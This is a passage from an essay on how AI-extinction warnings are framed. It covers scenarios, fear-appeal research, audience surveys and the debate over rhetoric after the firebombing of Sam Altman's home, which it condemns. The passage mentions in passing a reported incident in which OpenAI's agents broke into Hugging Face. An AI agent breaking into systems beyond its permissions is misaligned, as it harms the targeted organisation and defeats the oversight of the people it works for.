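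So the title wasn't a lie, but few readers would guess that meaning from it. Lifland told AXRP that the title made people focus on the date more than the authors had expected. In January 2026 the authors complained that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied they were confident about 2027. Several outlets also compared the authors' old most likely year with their new median, which made the change in their forecast look bigger than it was. The authors then added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword. A subtitle such as "An early but plausible scenario" from the start would have done more good.

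Their next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has a year in its title for a different reason. As Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the United States and China agree to delay it, as the team recommends. Someone who sees only the two titles could think the team has pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

Many people know *AI 2027* only from a video by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours announced the video in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), which carefully described what fast AI progress "could mean and how it could happen". The video opens much more confidently. The narrator calls the scenario "thoroughly researched" and a "month-by-month prediction", lists things Kokotajlo foresaw in 2021, and describes him as known for being "very early and very right" (transcribed in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*).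 The introduction to *AI 2027*, copied in Bmann Consulting's *Article: AI 2027*, lists the same successes but first says that the 2021 forecast "got many things wrong". Keeping those words would have added about two seconds to the video.

### Slaughterbots

The Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the short film *Slaughterbots*, released in November 2017, to support a treaty against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In the film, a cheerful executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and student activists. The story is undated and includes no forecast. At the end, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that the film is more than speculation, because it combines technologies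 that already exist.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had used fictional scenarios as a Pentagon planner, criticised the film a month later in "Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'", an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He didn't object to fiction and agreed that people could build such drones, but he thought a scenario had to be plausible to be useful. He thought this one depended on four things all being true: governments mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody finds a good defence, terrorists get hold of the drones, and terrorists can organise attacks on that scale. He suggested that something as simple as chicken wire would stop a drone that small.

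If each of the four assumptions independently had a 50% chance of being true, all four would be true about 6% of the time. But they aren't independent, because terrorists could get the drones much more easily if factories were making millions. Russell and three colleagues from the institute relied on this link in their reply, "Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'", in January 2018. They disputed Scharre's assumptions about production and defence, and argued that a treaty would help by preventing mass production.

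The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence for each side of the debate. Both armies use small explosive drones in enormous numbers, and both hang nets over roads to stop them. Human pilots still fly most of the drones, and nobody has used a swarm to massacre people selected by facial recognition.

Scharre's method is a good way to criticize any scenario because it shows the makers which assumptions they need to defend. The film's weakness is Russell's closing statement. It is true of the drone's parts, but viewers who have just watched a massacre may well apply it to the massacre. He could have said what already existed and what the film had made up.

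### Do stories change minds?

The best recent evidence on distant risks comes from two experiments in October 2026. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives with help from an AI system. In one experiment, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, it was about an attack on satellites that disrupted the writer's day. Other participants read an expert's story on the same subject, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

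| Effect of writing the story, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk feels closer, compared with reading | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Risk feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More support for action, compared with reading | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support for action, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

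An effect of 0.38 means the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 65% of the readers. But feeling closer didn't reliably change what people wanted done. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firmer views on science funding than on satellites, though they didn't test that directly. The science comparison is also uneven, because the readers got a hopeful story about a girl cured of cancer while the writers imagined being denied care.

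Some details backfired. The 14-month wait ranked second both among the things people said had worked and among the things they said hadn't. In the satellite experiment, 37% of substantive complaints were that the story wasn't plausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Other participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy.

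Neither experiment was about AI risk, and Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions only straight afterwards. They also warn that the method could make an invented danger feel just as close as a real one. A strong audience reaction doesn't show that the story is accurate.

Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) surveyed British cinemagoers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film about sudden climate change. Afterwards, people were more concerned about the climate but thought extreme events were less likely, and they had trouble telling the science from the drama. An extravagant film about AI could likewise make people more worried about AI but less likely to believe that the danger is real.

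### Choices for the maker

A label saying "this is fiction" is necessary but not enough. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) gave people a story about a murder in a shopping mall, and it generally influenced their beliefs just as much when it was labeled fiction as when it was labeled fact. A label at the start is also lost when somebody posts a clip without it. It is better to mark the invented scenes on screen and to say which elements are real, as Russell could have done.

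The odds should cover the story as told and, separately, its ending by any route. A label for *AI 2027* that reflected its authors' views in April 2025 might have read:

> This story is fiction. We set it in 2027 because that is one of the most likely years for AI to overtake people, but we think it will probably happen later. Many details are guesses, and the goals we gave the AI have at most a 20% chance of being right. We disagree about whether an AI that took control would kill everyone.

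Someone who creates a scenario or story but can't estimate how likely its ending is can still say that the particular story is unlikely and explain why it is worth telling anyway.

An alternative ending shows that the disaster isn't inevitable and which decision might prevent it. *AI 2027* has two endings, which Lifland says is partly because the team worried that a single one would make them look more certain than they were. But two endings side by side can look equally likely, and the team thought the bad one was more likely, so writers should say which ending they consider more likely. Both endings also assume that AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. For a sceptical audience, the most useful alternative might be one in which progress stalls in 2026, with an explanation of what would have to go wrong for the engineers.

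## Using fear, and measuring its effects

Telling people plainly that AI could kill them will frighten some of them, which isn't a fault in itself. Fear helps people deal with danger, as *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* points out, and a warning about a real danger has probably failed if it leaves everybody calm. But a message can also frighten people without giving them a reason to be afraid.

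### When fear fits the evidence

On Noggle's trickery account of manipulation, an emotion should suit the situation. The appropriate amount of fear depends on how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is, so even a small chance of extinction can justify some fear. The 2024 paper *Big bang, low bar* responds to a Nature editorial that called stories about extinction from AI "fearmongering". Its title refers to the principle that the greater the possible harm, the less evidence we should need before taking it seriously. We should still require some evidence, because otherwise we would have to take every imaginable disaster seriously.

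To check whether a draft's facts are alarming on their own, a writer can take out the music, pictures and adjectives and read what remains. An account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is alarming even in dull prose. If rcc is right about MIRI's November advertisement, the same cuts would leave little except the point that extinction would be bad.

People who warn about smaller harms can make the same mistake. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend vivid stories of present harms, such as the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, "regardless of how common they may be". This advice relies on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. The researchers acknowledge that such a story can make these deaths seem more common than they are. A campaigner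 who counts on this effect is relying on the audience to believe something false. Saying how often such deaths happen, or that nobody knows, would remove most of the problem.

### What experiments on fear appeals have found

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a more frightening message with a comparison group that received a milder one or none. The table gives effects in standard deviations. The last column converts each effect into the percentage of the comparison group that the average person who received the more frightening message would exceed, where 50% means no effect.

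| Comparison | Effect | Share exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 61% |
| With a statement that the recommended action is possible or will work | 0.43 | 67% |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 58% |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 67% |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 58% |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 (not significant) | 48% |

Fear appeals therefore work modestly, and they work better when people also hear about something effective they can do. Vaccine campaigns can easily offer that. Nobody can truthfully promise that a petition will prevent human extinction, though a campaigner who promises it anyway may gain signatures. An honest campaigner can say what the action has achieved so far. For example, ControlAI could report that nearly half of the politicians it briefed who weren't already supporters signed its statement, without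 suggesting that their signatures make anyone safe.

An editor has no good evidence that a terrifying version of a video will persuade more people than a frightening one. But the comparison uses only 21 samples, and a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

Messages that stressed only how severe the outcome would be changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed that the audience was personally at risk changed all three. This is another reason for an advertisement to explain why AI might kill the people watching instead of dwelling on how terrible that would be.

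Trippenbach and colleagues argue that talk of extinction triggers people's defences against thinking about their own death. The idea comes from terror management theory. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of the theory's predictions on 89 samples in which the message mentioned death, and found support for none. Extinction messages may still fail for other reasons.

About four-fifths of the samples concerned health, where the remedy is usually known to work. Only 71 samples measured whether people felt afraid. The studies recorded responses to experiments, not to real campaigns. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, recommended against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

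Other researchers are more sceptical. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which critics such as Kok and colleagues hold that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals backfire, but they have backfired in individual experiments. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one study that had measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

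### Sharing a warning without acting on it

The biggest test of gloomy messages outside health is about climate change. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 treatments or to a passage from a literary text. One treatment was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Participants then reported their beliefs, their support for climate policies and whether they would share climate information on social media. They could also do up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

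The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other treatment, but it appeared to reduce tree planting. It also seemed to lower support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change. Someone who judged the messages only by how widely they spread would have rated this one the best.

The treatments that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may have planted less partly because they ran out of patience. Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, and some of the harmful effects remained. They suggest that people may have felt that planting a few trees was futile against such a huge problem, but they didn't test that.

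In a linked forecasting experiment, neither academics nor the general public accurately predicted how the treatments would affect tree planting. Campaigners who trust their instincts about what moves people to act should probably be less confident.

A more personal approach didn't do better. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 1,654 American parents. Some read a factual report about the climate in 2050. Others read AI-written letters on the same subject, presented as coming from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own child. Every version described one future in which society acts and one in which it doesn't.

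The letters made parents feel more empathy for people in 2050, but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents donated a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letter from the parent's own child did no better than the stranger's. In an analysis the researchers hadn't planned, parents who read the letters also thought the good future was less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's.

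The groups may not be perfectly comparable, because the main analysis included only people who had read about both futures. That left 659 in the factual group but 480 in the group with letters from their child, and parents who disliked the letters may have been more likely to skip one. Even so, a campaigner thinking of sending people letters from children who died in an AI catastrophe has more reason to expect the letters to make people cry than to make them act.

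### A talk at Harvard

The study closest to a real attempt at persuading people about AI surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares summarised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

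In the surveys, respondents estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed "largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. Quoting the 70% as the audience's p(doom) leaves out that assumption.

The rise in the median also makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and most people didn't change their answer.

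| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one newcomer | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

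Newcomers may have changed their views most because the arguments were new to them, or because they were less able to spot weaknesses. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the audience, people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that they had updated their beliefs. But Scharrer's experiments with easy science articles suggest that an hour's talk can also make people surer than they should be.

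The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 57% of the people who completed both surveys had put the risk at 40% or higher before the talk. Their reactions are weak evidence of how people who would never attend might respond. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave without answering the second, the measured change is larger than the real one.

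There was also no control group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have raised their answers because they sensed what the speaker hoped for. Organisers of similar events could learn more at no extra cost by randomly assigning half the audience to answer before the talk and the other half after it. Nobody would then see the same question twice, although social pressure could still affect those who answer afterwards.

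### Other tests of AI messages

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits.

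The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and people remained more concerned about these harms than about extinction. In the second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline significant and wasn't replicated in the larger third experiment.

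This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people worry less about other things. It doesn't show whether extinction takes up time that legislators, journalists or funders would otherwise spend on present harms, which is what many of the critics mean.

Warning of extinction may still be a poor way to recruit people. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants to mobilise the public. Messages about jobs did best and those about existential risk did worst. The test only ranked the messages against each other and didn't measure whether anyone believed them or acted on them. It also came before the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation.

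Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened. In the first round, the script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which moved liberals somewhat but not conservatives. In the second, the script instead told the story of the Hugging Face breach, and people who had thought catastrophe implausible began to take the possibility seriously. Most hadn't heard of the breach, and many were horrified.

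Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, had no control group, and changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the second script admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have helped. Still, describing a real event gives people something to reason about instead of relying on their trust in a famous person.

Engagious also found that people supported all six regulations it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a group that wants only those regulations may not need to frighten anyone.

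### Admitting doubts and objections

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces an audience's trust, as campaigners may fear. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, 5,780 people were given facts and figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words rather than numbers.

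Communicators should therefore prefer giving a range to saying vaguely that nobody can be sure. But most of these figures were official statistics with fairly narrow ranges. Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI run from under 1% to over 90%, and people might well react differently to a range that wide. Kerr and colleagues' balanced text on vaccines is somewhat reassuring, because it stated uncertainties without losing readers' trust.

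A two-sided message states the main objections to its own claim and answers them. In a 1999 review of many experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found that such messages were slightly more persuasive than messages that left the objections out. Messages that mentioned objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive than those that left them out. So a writer who has a good answer to an objection can include both and be honest without being less persuasive. When the writer has no good answer, including the objection may lose some support, but leaving it out for that reason would fail the disclosure test.

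### Why raised concern is a poor measure

In a pilot study by Wilson, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent an average of three minutes on material about AI's catastrophic risks. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned, and Wilson took this as evidence that the material worked. But increased concern doesn't show that material is accurate, since a video falsely claiming that AI had already killed a thousand people would probably have made even more people concerned.

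Concern can rise for the wrong reason or go too far. An honest article should make a reader who is certain that AI will kill everyone by 2030 less worried, but a test based on raised concern would count this as a failure. It would be just as bad to judge a sceptic's article by how much it lowered concern.

People can also become more pessimistic about AI in general without being persuaded of the specific claim. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the 97 people who read about catastrophic dangers afterwards had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but the evidence on whether they had changed their minds about humans losing control was inconclusive.

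Understanding is only slightly harder to measure than concern. Hou and colleagues gave readers a comprehension test and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine answers right. Asking people to answer in their own words is better, because they can't guess from a list. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked people whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and why, then sorted the reasons of those who disagreed. In 2024, Rethink Priorities also asked about 1,500 British adults an open question to find out which risks came to mind unprompted.

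A test of a book, video or article could ask whether people can state its claim, the condition attached to it and one serious objection. For *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Shows understanding | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| What do the authors say will happen? | A superintelligence would kill everyone | Chatbots are starting to kill people |
| Under what condition? | If somebody builds one with anything like today's methods | It will happen whatever we do |
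| What would an informed critic say? | Engineers may fix problems gradually as AI improves | Only AI companies disagree |

Readers can answer all three questions well without agreeing with the book. A reader who can explain the argument but finds it unconvincing has understood it better than a frightened reader who can't explain it. The same questions work for a rebuttal, whose readers should be able to state the warning it rejects.

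To test a piece fairly, researchers should randomly assign people to it or to something unrelated, and have graders score the answers without knowing who saw what. They should ask again two weeks later, since people may remember a claim but forget its condition. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who can state the condition, a test needs about 400 people in each group. A small campaign that can't afford this can still show a draft to ten strangers and ask them the three questions. Ten people are too few for a reliable percentage, but if six of them think the authors predicted extinction in 2027, the draft should be revised.

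### Distress and hopelessness

Fear is unpleasant, so frightening people does them some harm even when the danger is real. A patient may accept that harm to learn about a disease they can treat. It is harder to justify for a teenager who comes across an extinction video at midnight and can do almost nothing about the risk.

Researchers have barely studied how much lasting distress AI warnings cause, but evidence from climate change shows why they should. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. A survey like this can't separate distress caused by messages from distress caused by climate change itself or by governments' failure to act.

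Hopelessness can also make a warning less effective. People who think disaster is certain have little reason to help prevent it, and a few may decide that threats or violence are the only options left. The drop in tree planting and the parents' lower hopes for a good future both suggest that gloom makes people give up, though neither proves it. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach described other defensive reactions in 1953. Some people stop paying attention, some become hostile to the communicator, and some play down the threat.

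Reassurance has to be as honest as the warning. A writer who thinks extinction is likely shouldn't invent hope to make viewers feel better, but can truthfully say that nobody has yet built a superintelligence and that many AI researchers expect things to go well. The writer can also state the video's topic at the start, so that people who are already anxious can choose not to watch.

Anyone who tests a message should ask about these harms directly. One useful question is whether people agree that nothing anyone does now will make a difference. If viewers are more likely than the comparison group to agree two weeks after watching, the makers should change the message, even if it also made viewers more concerned about AI.

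## Assigning blame and calling for action

People who warn that AI could kill everyone usually also say who is to blame and what the audience should do. They have had more reason to choose those words carefully since April 2026, because prosecutors accuse a man who feared extinction from AI of trying to murder the head of an AI company.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco property of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. Soon after 5 a.m., police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away.

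Most of the other details are allegations. In *Criminal Complaint* (2026), the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos says surveillance video shows the same man at both places. Villalobos also says the man hit the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Officers reportedly found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document on him. According to Villalobos, the document said the man had killed or tried to kill Altman, discussed "our impending extinction", and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

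The man faces two federal charges, one carrying five to 20 years in prison, and state charges including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to Courthouse News's *Suspect in OpenAI CEO's home attack pleads not guilty to state charges*. His lawyer had earlier called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

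On July 8, the court heard that the accused man had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defence wasn't seeking diversion at that point. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. Anyone who writes about the case should check what has happened since, and shouldn't call him the attacker unless a court has convicted him.

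Some early accounts were less careful. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a federal prosecutor promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* left out the condition and reported that federal authorities were already calling it terrorism. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have helped plan the attack, but the call is weak evidence of that.

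Two days after the firebombing, the San Francisco Standard reported an apparent second attack on Altman's home. Police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun, and OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman. The newspaper had also printed his address and a photograph of the house. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the newspaper's coverage the most irresponsible reaction of all.

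### PauseAI and the other responses

The suspect had posted 34 messages on the public Discord chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Mowshowitz writes that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, and that the suspect held no formal role in the group and took part in none of its campaigns. Fox LA dates the activity to two years before the attack. Almost anyone can join a public chat server, so his posts don't show that PauseAI influenced him, and he may have joined because he was already afraid of AI.

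PauseAI condemned the attack. Its statement also described PauseAI as "that peaceful path" and said the danger of such extreme acts was exactly why the world needed a thriving pause movement. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of talk could inflame the situation. It also sounds like recruitment, and a hostile reader could take it to mean that more violence will follow if the movement fails. A condemnation of violence is better if it doesn't also promote the organization issuing it.

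The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) avoids the problem. In five sentences, Anthony Aguirre expresses relief that nobody was hurt, calls the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible", asks for the law to take its course and rejects intimidation as well as violence. He doesn't mention the institute's policies.

Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" while they debated it. That was generous of someone whose home had just been attacked, but he didn't say which rhetoric he meant.

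### Whether talk of extinction feeds violence

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Jordyn Abrams, 2026) argues that people who believe the end is near become more willing to take risks, and therefore to support or commit extreme acts. The Islamic State used visions of the last days to excuse its brutality. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, justified nearly 20 years of bombings as a way to prevent the disaster he expected from modern technology. Abrams also describes the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence.

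Before the attack, the suspect said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams writes that this mindset led him to attack Altman. No court had found that he attacked anyone, and his lawyers say he was psychotic, so Abrams claims more than anyone knew.

The examples all come from violent movements, so they can't show how often apocalyptic beliefs lead to violence. Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone. Campaigners against nuclear weapons also warned for decades that humanity might destroy itself, and most of them were peaceful.

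Still, a very small effect could matter when the audience is very large. Suppose a post reaches 100 million people and makes one in 50 million violent. It would produce two attackers, and no survey of its readers could detect the effect. Nobody knows the real figure, which could be zero. Writers therefore can't rule out the danger by pointing out that nearly all their readers are peaceful, though critics would need more than a single attack to show that it exists.

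Abrams says that AI companies must be open about the risks but avoid "doomerism", and that the discussion should rest on facts rather than fear. This is good advice for a speaker who exaggerates, but it is less help to a researcher who sincerely believes that extinction is likely, because even a calm, accurate statement of that belief sounds like doomerism.

Others do ask for silence. After the attack, one commentator wrote that people who promote the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to violence and had to stop. As Mowshowitz points out, the commentator gave no argument about whether the idea is true. If it is, people have to be told about the disaster before anyone can prevent it. Open criticism is the best way to find out if the idea is false. A rule against stating it would apply whether or not it was true, and would keep the public from finding out.

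Some critics call warnings about AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes an attack likely even though nobody can predict who will carry it out. The writer Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the term unfalsifiable. That objection is fair when people use the term to explain a single attack, since they could blame almost any earlier criticism of the victim. But the general claim that some kinds of speech increase violence can in principle be tested by comparing how often attacks follow different kinds of speech.

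### Incitement, and what the law leaves to conscience

In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had said at a rally that there might be revenge against the government. The Court ruled that the government may punish a speaker for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it.

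All three parts of the test matter. In Hess v. Indiana (1973), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of an anti-war protester who had said the crowd would take the street later, partly because "later" wasn't imminent. A book that predicts extinction and asks for a treaty is far from meeting this test. Calling an executive a murderer in a video probably isn't incitement either, though it could raise other legal questions, such as defamation. Threats fall under a separate rule, and many other countries restrict more speech than the United States does.

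An ethical limit can reasonably be stricter than the legal one. The legal test determines when the state may punish somebody, and it protects a lot of harmful speech because officials could use a broader test to jail their critics. A writer who cuts a sentence takes away nobody's freedom. Writers can also consider what a disturbed reader might do next month, which falls outside the legal requirement of imminence, and they can often find safer wording with the same meaning. The newspaper that printed Altman's address may well have had a legal right to do so, but readers didn't need the address to understand the story.

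### "If you really believed it, you'd be violent"

Many people on social media answered the condemnations by taunting AI campaigners. They argued that if the campaigners truly thought Altman was about to cause human extinction, they would approve of killing him, so they were either dangerous or didn't believe what they said. Mowshowitz collected about a dozen versions of this taunt, including one in which someone asked a campaigner why she didn't bomb a data centre.

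The inference fails for many other beliefs. Millions of Americans consider abortion to be murder, and very few of them have attacked a clinic. Some supporters of faster AI development believe that every delay costs lives because AI will cure diseases, and nearly all of them refrain from violence against safety campaigners. People can believe that something terrible is about to happen and still believe that killing is wrong or wouldn't help.

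Yudkowsky gives the second reason in "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction", an essay he published after the attack. He argues that superintelligence built in any country would kill people everywhere, so only a worldwide ban can prevent this. Removing one executive wouldn't stop that person's company, and ruining one company would only free its chips for competitors. If one researcher didn't make the next discovery, another would make it a few months later. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. He compares violence to a desperate parent killing puppies to save a child with cancer, even though "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer". Violence would also lose the movement the public sympathy it needs to get a treaty.

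The comparison is memorable but doesn't match how an attacker is likely to think, because Altman has some influence over AI, while puppies have nothing to do with cancer. The argument about replaceable people and competing companies is a better response to that reasoning.

Some readers complained that the essay dwells on whether violence works, as if Yudkowsky would accept it if it did. Mowshowitz calls this complaint perhaps the worst argument of all. He thinks people focus on effectiveness because nearly everybody already agrees that murder is wrong, so the part that needs explaining is whether it would help. He adds that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. When asked directly, Yudkowsky denied that he would approve of terrorism that worked, and pointed to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)".

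That essay answers by appealing to moral rules. People are very good at convincing themselves that a harmful act serves everyone, and those who seize power or kill for a cause usually feel sure that they are an exception to the rules. Someone who concludes that a particular murder would save the world should therefore trust the rule against murder more than their own reasoning. A simpler version of the argument is that Altman has a right not to be killed, and other people's fears about AI don't take it away. This version doesn't depend on human error.

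A public statement against violence needs the moral rule as well as the practical argument, because the practical argument depends on predictions. It won't persuade a reader who decides that some person is irreplaceable, or that a few months' delay is worth having. The same weighing of consequences that seemed to excuse a misleading video would also seem to excuse a killing. But a reader who is already considering violence may have stopped listening to moral rules, and might still listen to evidence that violence would fail. So it makes sense to state the rule first, without conditions, and then explain why violence wouldn't work.

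### What research says about violent protest

Yudkowsky says that movements with nonviolent doctrines succeed more often, especially in places with functioning police. Orazani and colleagues (2021) tested part of this in a meta-analysis. In the experiments they reviewed, people read news articles about real or invented protests and then rated how favourably they viewed the protesters' cause.

Nonviolent protest increased support by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to put the average reader above about 60% of the comparison group. The estimate for violent protest was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so the experiments detected neither a benefit nor a harm to the cause from violence. This is good evidence for choosing peaceful protest, but it doesn't support Mowshowitz's claim that nothing hurts a cause more than violence.

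Reading about a riot in an experiment is also very different from living through a campaign. The ratings can't show whether violence frightens officials into giving way or pushes them into a crackdown. Researchers may be reluctant to publish a result that favours violence, which would bias any review. Few of the protests can have resembled an attempt to burn down a named person's home at night, which people might judge far more harshly.

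The best-known historical comparison is by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Most of the campaigns sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence, and some groups may have turned to violence because they were already losing. The difference is still large, and it doesn't support the view that violence is more effective.

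### Calling people murderers

Mowshowitz distinguishes describing what AI might do from condemning the people who build it. He accepts "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" from a speaker who believes it, but he wants speakers to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they think the words are accurate. He also wants speakers to stop saying that companies brought an attack on themselves, or that violence is the inevitable result of nobody stopping those companies.

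A speaker who leaves out the word "murderer" holds back a sincere opinion but can still give the whole warning, with every fact about the danger, so the earlier objection to hiding one's fears doesn't apply. If an interviewer asks directly for a moral judgement, however, a soft answer could mislead.

Three sentences show where the line is clear and where it isn't.

The first is "If a company builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die." It states a condition and a result without judging anyone's character. Mowshowitz would allow it from a speaker who puts the chance of that result, given the condition, at roughly 90% or more, but a speaker who puts it at 30% should say so.

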